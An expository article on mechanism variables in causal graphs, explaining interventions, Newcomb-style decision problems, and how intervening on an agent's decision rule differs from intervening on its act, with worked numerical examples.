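# Mechanism variables in causal graphs of decision problems, and their use in representing logical causality

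## Causal graphs and the decision problems they are tested on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The usual rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility, calculated by weighting the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent takes that option. This probability can be interpreted in more than one way when another part of the world depends on how the agent chooses, as when a predictor has already forecast the choice or a copy of the agent faces the same one, and the different interpretations favour different options.

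Since the 1990s, philosophers and computer scientists have used causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, to distinguish these readings. A mechanism variable is an extra node that fixes how another node in the graph responds to its inputs, so the graph can represent an agent's decision rule as well as its act. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses these nodes to compare the main decision theories, including in cases where two agents share a program and the link between them seems more logical than physical.

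### Bayesian networks

The simplest graph of this family is a Bayesian network. It has a node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes, and no route along the arrows ever returns to its starting point. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. A probability distribution goes with the graph, and the two fit together if the joint probability splits into one factor per node, each conditional only on that node's parents:

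P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built much of this theory, and his standard example is a wet pavement (Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*). The season X₁ influences whether it rains (X₂) and whether a sprinkler is on (X₃). Rain and sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet (X₄), and wetness influences whether it is slippery (X₅). The factorisation is

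P(x₁, …, x₅) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) P(x₃ | x₁) P(x₄ | x₂, x₃) P(x₅ | x₄).

Most of the information in a causal graph is in its missing arrows. For example, no arrow runs from season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only through the other variables. Without such omissions, a distribution over n yes-or-no variables needs a table with 2ⁿ entries.

As defined so far, a Bayesian network represents which variables carry information about which others, and its arrows need not be causal. For example, reversing the arrow from season to rain gives a network that fits exactly the same distributions, even though rain does not cause the season.

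That information travels along paths, where a path is any unbroken run of arrows, whichever way each one points. Whether a path is open depends on its shape and on what someone has observed:

- In a chain, A → M → B, the ends are correlated until someone observes M. Rain makes a slippery pavement more likely, but to a person who already knows that the pavement is wet, news of rain adds nothing about the slipperiness.
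- In a fork, A ← M → B, the ends are again correlated until someone observes M. Rain and sprinkler both vary with the season, and knowing the season removes that connection.
- In a collider, A → M ← B, the rule is reversed. The path is closed at first, and observing M, or anything downstream of M, opens it. Once the pavement turns out to be wet, ruling out rain makes the sprinkler the likelier explanation.

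A set of observed nodes blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in the set, or a collider whose middle node and all of that node's descendants are outside the set. If the observed nodes block every path between two variables, the variables are independent given those observations in every distribution that fits the graph. If any path is unblocked, the variables are dependent given those observations in almost all such distributions. The exceptions are distributions whose probabilities are so finely tuned that separate influences cancel out.

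### Seeing and doing

A causal Bayesian network adds a claim about the world: each arrow is a direct causal influence, and each factor describes a mechanism that someone could alter while leaving the others as they are. Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x from outside. To find its result, one deletes the factors belonging to X and keeps all the rest:

P(v | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every variable Vᵢ outside X,

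for all values v that agree with X = x. Values that disagree get probability zero. This is the truncated product, and a Bayesian network counts as causal when the formula gives the right distribution for every intervention on every set of its variables. On the graph, the operation erases the arrows into X. Turning the sprinkler on by hand removes the factor P(x₃ | x₁), since the season no longer has any bearing on the sprinkler. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry. The person who has just turned it on may not.

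In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable's value, from soft interventions, which replace its conditional distribution and may also change its parents. For example, a householder who adopts the policy of turning the sprinkler off whenever it rains makes a soft intervention. This adds an arrow from rain to sprinkler in the graph and a new table for P(x₃ | x₁, x₂), without fixing whether the sprinkler is on.

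The difference between seeing and doing matters for choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency (K) on 20% of days and cannot tell which days these are. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana (B) and get a migraine (M), each with probability 0.9 on deficient days and 0.1 on other days. Bananas neither cause nor prevent migraines. Eating a banana is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and a migraine reduces her utility by 20. She must decide whether to eat a banana.

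Suppose first that she conditions on eating the banana. The probability that she is deficient and eats a banana is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that she is not deficient and eats one is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Given that she eats a banana, the probability of deficiency is therefore 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and the probability of a migraine is about 0.65. If she doesn't eat one, the probability of a migraine is about 0.12. Her expected utility is roughly −12 with the banana and −2.4 without, so she should abstain.

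Now suppose she intervenes. The truncated product drops the factor P(b | k) and leaves the probability of deficiency at 20%. The probability of a migraine is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, whether or not she eats the banana. Her expected utility is −4.2 if she eats it and −5.2 if she doesn't, so she should eat it.

The two calculations differ because of one path, B ← K → M. Conditioning on B leaves this path open, so eating the banana is evidence of a migraine. Intervening on B removes the arrow from K to B, which breaks the path. A path that reaches the action through an arrow pointing into it is called a back-door path. If Cheryl learned the value of K from a blood test, that observation would block the path, and both calculations would value the banana at exactly one unit. In general, conditioning and intervening give the same answer when the observed variables block every back-door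 path and none of them is downstream of the action.

### Three problems

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has become the standard test. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. The contents of the box will not change.

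In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses these payoffs and a psychological twin, who reasons in the same way as the agent. MacDermott and colleagues rank the outcomes without assigning dollar amounts, and their agent faces an opponent with identical source code. The agent knows that this code will yield the same policy in both rooms, but she can learn what the policy does only by deciding.

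The two problems share one table of payoffs to the agent:

| The agent's choice | One-boxing predicted, or twin cooperates | Two-boxing predicted, or twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within either column, the lower row pays $1,000 more. But an agent with an accurate predictor or a faithful twin can expect to end up at the top left or the bottom right, and the top left is far better. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure, as the table illustrates. It is less clear whether one graph can represent both, because a predictor is a separate system that models the agent, while a twin runs the same procedure as the agent.

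Transparent Newcomb, a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, keeps the payoffs and the predictor but makes both boxes transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. The predictor has filled the second box if and only if she expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Even when the agent finds the second box empty, the forecast was about what the agent would do if it were full.

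A graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the decision D, the prediction P and the utility U. Arrows run from D and P into U because the payoff depends on both. D and P are also correlated. An ordinary Bayesian network can represent this with an arrow D → P, but in a causal network that arrow would mean that do(D = d) changes a prediction the predictor has already made. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the simplest fix is to add a common cause, a node for the agent's predisposition to one-box or two-box, with arrows into D and P. The back-door path from D to U then runs through a fork at this node. The transparent version also needs an arrow from P to D, because the agent observes the prediction before acting.

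### Two ways to compute expected utility

The two established theories take these graphs and ask for different quantities. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent picks the act d that maximises

E[U | D = d, Obs = obs],

where Obs stands for whatever the agent has observed before deciding. In Newcomb's problem that is nothing relevant, and in the transparent version it is the state of the second box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent maximises

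E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs].

An evidential agent prefers the act that would be the best news, while a causal agent prefers the act with the best effects. Pearl takes the causal side in *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021), where he describes an agent's options as interventions and defines their expected utility using interventional probabilities.

EDT's formula works with any Bayesian network, and one could in principle estimate the network's probabilities by watching similar agents face the same problem. CDT's formula needs a causal network. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a randomised trial could provide the probabilities, with an experimenter assigning acts to similar agents, provided that the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. EDT also requires the agent to give every option some probability of being chosen. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an agent who is already certain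 that she will two-box cannot condition on one-boxing, so EDT cannot compare that option with two-boxing.

The two formulas give the same number when an act correlates only with things it causes, as in most everyday choices. Some philosophers hope to extend this agreement to the hard cases. Wolfgang Schwarz attributes to Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour the view that everyone should compute with conditional probabilities, and that the real dispute is over whether to regard one's own act as an intervention. If Cheryl believes she is intervening when she picks up a banana, she should also believe that no arrow runs from K to B on this occasion, and then conditioning gives the causal answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that EDT might escape its counterexamples in this way, if there is a principled reason why a deliberating agent must always see herself as intervening.

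It is easy enough to accept that an agent's act has become independent of her predisposition when she is choosing breakfast, but harder when she faces Newcomb's problem. There, she must also think that her act has become independent of the prediction, even though the problem assumes that the predictor is good at predicting people who are deliberating about this same choice.

EDT and CDT suppose that D = d in different ways, but both suppose something about the act. But the predictor in Transparent Newcomb responds to how the agent would act given a certain observation, which is a fact about her decision rule, and the twin shares the agent's entire program. An agent could instead suppose a change in the rule that produces her act or, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, in the output of the mathematical function she computes. This raises the question of which node an agent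 should imagine changing when she deliberates.

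## What a mechanism variable is

An ordinary causal graph represents an agent's decision rule by the conditional distribution attached to her decision, just as it represents the habits of whoever runs the sprinkler by the table P(x₃ | x₁). She can suppose that her rule is different by changing her distribution. But she can't use the graph to work out what else in the world would differ along with it, because arrows run between nodes and the distribution isn't a node. A mechanism variable is a node whose value is the distribution, so arrows can connect it to other variables.

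MacDermott and colleagues define a mechanised causal Bayesian network as a causal Bayesian network whose variables fall into two groups. The object-level variables are the ordinary ones, such as an act, a prediction or a payoff. The rest are mechanism variables. Each object-level variable V has exactly one mechanism variable Ṽ among its parents, and the value of Ṽ sets the distribution P(V | Pa_V), where Pa_V now stands for V's object-level parents only. Once all the mechanisms have values, the object-level variables factorise as before, with each factor's table written in:

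P(v₁, …, vₙ | ṽ₁, …, ṽₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ, ṽᵢ)

The mechanism of a decision D is its decision rule, D̃. Suppose a householder checks whether it is raining and then turns the sprinkler on or leaves it off. Her decision has two values, but D̃ has four if she doesn't randomise: always on, always off, on only in dry weather, and on only in rain. If she does randomise, a value of D̃ is a pair of probabilities of turning the sprinkler on, one for rain and one for dry weather. MacDermott and colleagues mostly keep to deterministic rules and treat a randomising agent as one who observes something like a coin toss before she acts. An agent who observes nothing has one deterministic rule per act, so the values of D̃ and D match one to one. D̃ and D are still separate nodes, and supposing a change in one is different from supposing a change in the other.

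*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) names three kinds of edge in such a graph. Object-level edges connect ordinary variables, functional edges run from each mechanism to the variable it controls, and mechanism edges run from one mechanism to another. Without mechanism edges, which allow one table to depend on another, the new graph would be little more than the old one with its tables labelled.

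### From parameters to mechanisms

Nodes of this kind appeared in statistics two decades earlier, where they were used to state when the effects of an intervention can be inferred from observational data. Kenton and colleagues trace them to a 2002 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. In one of the paper's graphs, every variable has an extra parent, a parameter that fixes its distribution. Dawid acknowledged that these parameters might be linked but did not pursue the links.

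Dawid also used a simpler device, the intervention indicator. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2021), a medical treatment T has an indicator F_T with three settings. At 1 the patient receives the active treatment, at 0 the control, and at the idle setting whatever treatment they would normally receive. An arrow runs from F_T to T, but none runs from F_T to the patient's response Y. The missing arrow represents the causal assumption that, given the treatment a patient received, the response does not depend on whether someone imposed it. If this assumption holds, hospital records can predict the effect of treating, but it will usually be wrong if sicker patients tend to seek the treatment.

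Later work gave the indicators more settings. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012), which credits the framework to Dawid and Vanessa Didelez, describes "regime indicators" whose values are whole strategies. A strategy may draw a variable at random from a distribution that depends on earlier observations, as when a doctor adjusts a dose to the last blood test. The value of such an indicator is already a conditional distribution, like the value of a mechanism variable. The graphs also have a similar shape. In *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), each indicator has a single arrow, into the variable it intervenes on. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) points out that an ordinary causal graph makes the same assumptions as a diagram with an indicator attached to every variable. None of these graphs needs arrows between the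 indicators, since the experimenter sets them from outside.

Those arrows came from game theory. In 2003 Daphne Koller and Brian Milch asked when the best rule for one decision depends on the rule used for another, and drew the answer as a separate graph with a node for each decision rule. Hammond and colleagues extended this to every variable in a game. In their mechanised games, an agent's rule can depend on other agents' rules and on the parameters behind chance events and payoffs. Kenton and colleagues use a variant, the mechanised structural causal model, which doesn't label nodes as decisions or utilities in advance, because they want to discover by experiment which nodes are which.

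### The mouse and the cheese

Their smallest example has a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy. Its final position (X) matches its decision with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets utility U = 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

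The object-level graph is D → X → U. The value of X̃ is p, because p fixes how position depends on the decision. The value of Ũ is q, because q fixes how utility depends on position. D̃ is the mouse's rule, which here is "go left" or "go right".

If the mouse decides to go right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It can keep its footing and find the cheese on the right, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or it can slide left and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The total is 0.70. Deciding to go left gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so the best rule is "go right".

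Now let an experimenter change q to 0.1 and leave the ice alone. The two totals swap, and the best rule becomes "go left". The same happens if she leaves the cheese alone and makes the floor so slippery that p falls to 0.25:

| Ice and cheese | Expected utility of left | Expected utility of right | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Go right |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Go left |
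| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Go left |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Go right |

An arrow Ũ → D̃ means that some change in Ũ, with every other mechanism held fixed, changes D̃. The first two rows of the table show such a change, so the graph includes this arrow. It also includes X̃ → D̃, because of the first and third rows. Not every change has to affect D̃. The advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and only its sign affects the rule, so the mouse still goes right if q moves from 0.9 to 0.6. There is no arrow from D̃ to Ũ because retraining the mouse would not move the cheese.

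Ties can make the test show an arrow that isn't there. At p = 0.5 the two rules are equally good, so a mouse might switch between them arbitrarily. Kenton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an agent breaks ties in a fixed order.

The arrow Ũ → D̃ runs from the payoff mechanism back to the decision rule, even though the mouse decides before it reaches any cheese. For the payoff mechanism to influence the rule, the mouse must have some way to become aware of a change in that mechanism, and the natural way is repetition. Kenton and colleagues show this with a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and receives a reward. The reward mechanism in round one affects the reward in round one, which affects the algorithm's policy in round two. Leaving the first round's choice and reward out of the graph gives a direct arrow from the first reward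 mechanism to the second policy. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds then gives an arrow from "the" reward mechanism to "the" policy, although all the causation ran forwards in time.

Kenton and colleagues define agents by these incoming arrows. Roughly, an agent is a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether the modeller includes its design or takes the finished device as given. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the finished thermostat keeps following the same rule, so the rule has no incoming arrow. But a designer who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so a model that includes the design has the arrow. The same choice comes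 up for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, whose policy usually adapts during training and is frozen afterwards.

### Changing an act and changing a rule

A mechanised graph has two places to intervene on a decision. The intervention do(D = left) represents pushing the mouse left on one trial. It cuts every arrow into D, including the one from D̃, so the mouse's rule is still "go right" and nothing that depends on the rule changes. The intervention do(D̃ = "go left") replaces the rule itself, so the mouse goes left and any other mechanism that responds to D̃ responds too.

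The same distinction applies to the mouse's surroundings. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese on a single trial, so that q is 0.1, and the mouse cannot tell. It still goes right and gets the cheese with probability 0.30. If she makes the change on every trial, the mouse learns to go left and gets the cheese with probability 0.70. The one-off change is an object-level intervention, while the lasting change is a mechanism intervention. On this reading, one measures a mechanism by watching many trials after the learning has settled, although an exact measurement would take infinitely many.

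Hammond and colleagues distinguish post-policy from pre-policy interventions. A post-policy intervention comes after the agents have fixed their decision rules, so they cannot adapt to it. A pre-policy intervention comes before, and the agents choose their rules knowing about it. The distinction depends on what the agents know when they choose their rules, not on the order of moves within the game.

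The difference grows when there is more than one agent. In their running example, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system has access to the worker's education but not their temperament. The worker gains 5 units of utility from a job and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The game has several equilibria, which are pairs of decision rules where each rule is a best response to the other. In one equilibrium, lazy workers never go to university, hard workers go half the time, and the firm hires every graduate and four-fifths of non-graduates. The worker's expected utility is then 4.

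A lottery could instead send each worker to university with probability 0.5, regardless of temperament. If the lottery is post-policy, the firm keeps its old rule. A worker who is sent to university gets the job and pays an average cost of 1.5, for a utility of 3.5. One who isn't sent gets the job with probability 0.8, for an expected utility of 4. The average is 3.75. If the lottery is pre-policy, the firm knows that a degree no longer indicates temperament. Hiring everyone would now earn it 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average, and rejecting everyone would lose it 0.5, so it hires everyone. The worker's expected utility rises to 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25, as Hammond and colleagues report.

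Both versions replace the worker's behaviour with the same coin toss. In the graph, the post-policy lottery changes the distribution of the worker's act and nothing upstream of it. The pre-policy lottery intervenes on the worker's decision rule, which affects the firm's rule through the mechanism edge from one to the other. Earlier work often treated a soft intervention on a variable as a hard intervention on its mechanism. Hammond and colleagues accept this as essentially harmless for a single agent who keeps track of enough of her earlier decisions, but the two interventions have different effects once other agents' rules respond.

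### Mechanisms that depend on one another

Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged and knowing one gives no information about the others. This assumption is very plausible for physical laws. For example, countries differ in how much of their land is at high altitude, but the law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in all of them.

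The mouse violates both parts. Changing q changes the mouse's rule, and an observer who knows that the floor is only moderately icy can infer from the rule "go right" that the cheese is probably on the right. Kenton and colleagues conclude that independence fails for an agent's decision rule and any mechanism relevant to choosing that rule. They suggest that this limits methods that rely on independence when the data come from people or learning systems.

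The truncated product assumes that one can alter a single factor and keep the rest. This assumption fails if the graph has only object-level nodes, because moving the cheese for good also alters the factor for D. It holds in the mechanised graph, where the intervention do(Ũ = 0.1) keeps the factor P(D̃ | X̃, Ũ), which describes how the mouse's rule responds to its circumstances. The way the mouse arrives at a rule is therefore modular, though the rule itself can vary.

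Not every mechanism needs an arrow into every rule. In the job market, the firm's payoffs matter to the worker only because they affect how the firm hires. Once the firm's rule is given, its payoffs don't help in choosing the worker's rule, so there is no direct arrow from the mechanism for those payoffs to the worker's rule. Koller and Milch's test, as generalised by Kenton and colleagues, finds the arrows from the object-level graph alone. To see whether Ṽ matters to D̃, one attaches a dummy parent to V and checks for an unblocked path from the dummy to the agent's later payoffs, given the decision and what she observed. In the mouse's graph, a dummy attached to X has a path through X to U that is open even when D is known.

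For Hammond and colleagues, mechanism edges lead only into decision rules, and the parameters of the game are fixed and known to everyone. Kenton and colleagues also allow edges into other mechanisms, as in their example of a content recommender. The recommender chooses what to show a user, and its reward is the number of clicks that a model of the user predicts. If its builders fitted the model to past users' clicks, then a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and through them the recommender's policy. If they obtained the predictions in some other way, there may be no such dependence. The two systems have the same object-level graph. Earlier work used that graph to argue that a system of this kind has no incentive to influence users' opinions, but the argument fails if there is an arrow from the users' reactions to the reward mechanism. Newcomb's problem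 also needs edges into mechanisms other than decision rules, because the arrow D̃ → P̃ goes into the mechanism of a prediction.

Mechanism edges can also form loops, which object-level edges cannot. For example, suppose two drivers are approaching each other on a narrow road, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. Each driver's best rule depends on the other's, so an arrow runs each way between their decision rules. The loop represents two conditions that the rules must satisfy together, not a sequence of events in which each choice precedes the other. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" each satisfy these conditions. Other games have no solution in deterministic rules, such as a game in which one player wants their two coins to match and the other wants them to differ.

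With a loop, one can no longer multiply factors from the top of the graph downwards. Hammond and colleagues give each decision a "rationality relation", which lists the acceptable rules for each setting of the other mechanisms, and look for all combinations of rules that satisfy every relation at once. If the relations require best responses and each agent has a single decision, these combinations are the Nash equilibria of the game. A causal question may then have several answers, one per equilibrium, or none. In their formal treatment, Kenton and colleagues assume that there is exactly one solution under every intervention. This assumption is convenient but would exclude the example of the two drivers. MacDermott and colleagues define their graphs as causal Bayesian networks, so strictly speaking their graphs have no loops.

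### Noise, common causes and indicators

A mechanism variable is different from a noise term. In a structural causal model, each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and an unobserved noise term, so all the chance in the model comes from the noise. In the mouse example, the mechanism is that the mouse slips a quarter of the time, and the noise determines whether it slips on a particular trial. Modellers conventionally treat noise as impossible to observe or set, whereas a mechanised model assumes that there is a definite way to observe and set a mechanism.

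A conditional distribution also doesn't determine how the noise works. Suppose an agent goes right with probability one half whether she sees a red light or a green one. She might toss a coin and go right on heads under either light, or she might go right on heads under red and on tails under green. Both methods give the same distribution, but if she saw red and went right, she would also have gone right under green with the first method and not with the second. Hammond and colleagues note that infinitely many functions usually fit a given decision rule, so answering such counterfactual questions requires a further assumption about how the agent randomises.

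An ordinary common cause, like Cheryl's potassium deficiency, is an object-level variable. It can have any number of object-level children, and the model needs a table for how each of them responds to it. A mechanism variable has exactly one object-level child, and its value is that child's table. It can affect the rest of the object level only through that child or through other mechanisms. This difference matters less for tracing the flow of information. If D̃ influences another mechanism, it is the middle of a fork, and observing the act D is evidence about the variables on the other branch.

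That kind of inference requires D̃ to have a probability distribution, which Dawid's indicators lack. An indicator has, in the words of *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013), "the logical status of a parameter". Every probability in the model is conditional on the indicator's setting, and the setting itself has no probability. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) suggests that a graph with such non-random nodes is the cleanest representation of causality. This suits a statistician who chooses the regime herself, and Dawid adds indicators only where an intervention would be meaningful. But an evidential agent who treats her act as evidence about her own rule must have been uncertain about the rule beforehand, so a non-random node would not work for her. Mechanised games are somewhere in between. Their rationality relations specify which rules are acceptable but not how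 likely each one is, although Hammond and colleagues allow a modeller to add a probability distribution over policies.

D̃ records which input-output map is in force, not how it is computed. A mouse that works out the expected utilities and a mouse that turns right out of habit can both have D̃ = "go right". If the cheese moves for good, only the calculating mouse changes its rule, and this difference shows up in the arrows into D̃. Two programs that compute the same outputs in different ways also have the same decision rule, as do two copies of a single program. Equal values of two mechanism variables therefore don't show whether changing one would change the other.

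## Newcomb's problem with the decision rule drawn in

In Newcomb's problem, the connection between the decision D and the prediction P is hard to draw because the two are strongly correlated even though the agent's choice can't change the prediction.

### Connecting the act to the prediction

MacDermott and colleagues start from the simplest graph, which has a non-causal arrow D → P. A modeller completes it by adding the probability that the agent one-boxes and a table of probabilities for the prediction given her act, with 0.99 for a correct prediction and 0.01 for an incorrect one. An evidential agent needs nothing more. A causal agent can't use this graph, because do(D = one-box) would give the same answer as conditioning on one-boxing. Reversing the arrow doesn't help, since changing the prediction wouldn't change her choice either.

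The predisposition graph replaces D → P with a common cause C, so do(D) does not change the prediction. But the modeller has to decide where the predictor's mistakes come from. Schwarz points out in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that the predictor may have imperfect access to the agent's predisposition, or the predisposition may not determine the act.

A two-boxer's chance of finding the million depends on whether the error comes from the predictor or the agent. Suppose that 90% of people are predisposed to one-box. If people always follow their predispositions and the predictor misreads 1% of them, a two-boxer has a 1% chance of finding the million. Now suppose that the predictor reads every predisposition correctly but 1% of people act against theirs. Then 0.9% of all people are predisposed to one-box but take two boxes, and 9.9% are predisposed to two-box and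 do so. A two-boxer therefore has a chance of 0.9/10.8, or about 8%, of finding the million, although the predictor is still right 99% of the time overall. The calculations below assume that the agent always follows her rule and that all the error is the predictor's.

The predisposition graph also has the same shape as the graph of the smoking lesion problem, which many people judge differently from Newcomb's problem. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent can reuse her Newcomb graph here by changing the labels, so that the lesion replaces the predisposition to two-box and survival replaces the full box. But a predictor makes a forecast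 by working out how the agent will choose, which a lesion does not do. The graph shows the node C only as a cause of two things and cannot show whether that cause is the agent's own way of choosing.

In the mechanised graph, D̃ → D replaces the arrow from the predisposition to the act, and D̃ → P̃ → P replaces the arrow from the predisposition to the prediction. The payoff mechanism Ũ stays constant, so MacDermott and colleagues leave it out. The agent observes nothing relevant, so D̃ is either "one-box" or "two-box". The value of P̃ is the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, which is 0.99 if D̃ is "one-box" and 0.01 if it is "two-box".

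The arrow D̃ → P̃ represents the predictor's sensitivity to the agent's rule. For a less skilful predictor, only the table for that arrow would need to change. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion would cause both D̃ and the cancer, with no arrow from D̃ to the cancer, so the two problems no longer share a graph. D̃ can also list a response to each possible observation, which will matter once the agent can see the prediction. In the original Newcomb's problem, however, adding D̃ only makes the graph more explicit, because renaming C as D̃ leaves every probability the same if the predisposition determines the act.

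### What each supposition gives

An evidential agent conditions on D. Her act reveals her rule completely, so how unsure she was of it beforehand doesn't matter. If she one-boxes, her rule is "one-box", the box is full with probability 0.99, and her expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, her expected utility is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for one-boxing.) The information travels along the back-door path D ← D̃ → P̃ → P → U.

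A causal agent uses do(D), which removes the arrow D̃ → D. The act is no longer evidence about the rule, so the box is full with the same probability q whichever act she considers. If she gives probability π to having the rule "one-box", then q = 0.99π + 0.01(1 − π). One-boxing is worth $1,000,000q, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000q + $1,000(1 − q), which is $1,000 more. An agent who is certain that her rule is "one-box" compares $990,000 with $991,000. One who knows that she follows CDT, and will therefore two-box, compares $10,000 with $11,000.

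Intervening on D̃ changes the act and the prediction together:

| Supposition | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on D | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| do(D) | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
| do(D̃) | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Conditioning on D and intervening on D̃ give the same answer here because D reveals D̃ and nothing in the graph causes D̃. They give different answers in the smoking lesion problem. If the lesion determines the agent's rule, conditioning on the act gives $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. The intervention do(D̃) cuts the arrow from the lesion to the rule, and smoking comes out $1,000 ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call this example "badly confused", partly because nobody in a population of evidential agents would smoke, so the correlation that is supposed to worry them would not exist.

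Their main objection to do(D) is that it makes an agent imagine things she knows to be impossible. Suppose the predictor is perfect and a causal agent has just two-boxed and received $1,000. She says that if she had taken one box, she would have left with nothing. In the graph, her answer describes a state where her rule and the prediction are both "two-box" but she takes one box, which means a perfect predictor has made a mistake.

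An agent who intervenes on D can defend two-boxing by appeal to dominance, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument already assumes do(D), since it holds the contents fixed while the act varies. Someone who instead holds fixed the match between rule and prediction will find that one-boxing dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that dominance can't settle which node an agent should vary, but this doesn't show that she should vary the decision rule, D̃.

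Imagining an impossible state can lead an agent to choose badly even when no predictor is awarding prizes. In Death in Damascus, an agent must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. Death has perfectly predicted where she will go and will be waiting there. Survival is worth $1,000,000. A causal agent, who evaluates her options with do(D), prefers whichever option she doesn't expect to choose. The philosopher James Joyce proposes that she settle on the probabilities that make both options look equally good, which means a 50.05% probability of staying. Each option then seems to be worth $499,500. Now someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Deciding by the coin would give her a real 50% chance of survival, but she values it at $499,500 as well, so she won't pay the $1, and she dies.

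### The rule at prediction time and the rule at choice time

The calculation with do(D̃) depends on the arrow D̃ → P̃, which has a timing problem. The predictor examined the agent before filling the box, but the agent is deliberating now. If deliberation settles her rule, that rule comes too late to have caused the forecast.

To see what follows, split D̃ in two. Let D̃₀ be the agent's rule when the predictor examines her, and D̃₁ the rule in force when she chooses. The arrows are D̃₀ → P̃ → P for the forecast and D̃₀ → D̃₁ → D for the act. No arrow runs from D̃₁ to P̃, since physical causes don't work backwards. If people normally keep their rules, then D̃₁ matches D̃₀ and the observed correlations are the same as before. Interventions on the two nodes have different results:

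| Intervention | "One-box" | "Two-box" |
|---|---|---|
| Set D̃₀, and let D̃₁ follow | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Set D̃₁, when D̃₀ was "one-box" | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Set D̃₁, when D̃₀ was "two-box" | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Setting the decision rule D̃₁ cuts the arrow from D̃₀ and does not change the forecast, so two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, just as it did under do(D), which sets the act.

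This remains true even if the predictor is clever enough to anticipate that some agents will adopt "one-box" before she examines them and switch afterwards. Her forecast then depends on the agent's whole state when she examines them, including their tendency to reconsider. That state is also a cause of D̃₁, so D̃₁ may be almost perfectly correlated with the forecast, but a physical intervention on D̃₁ still doesn't change the forecast.

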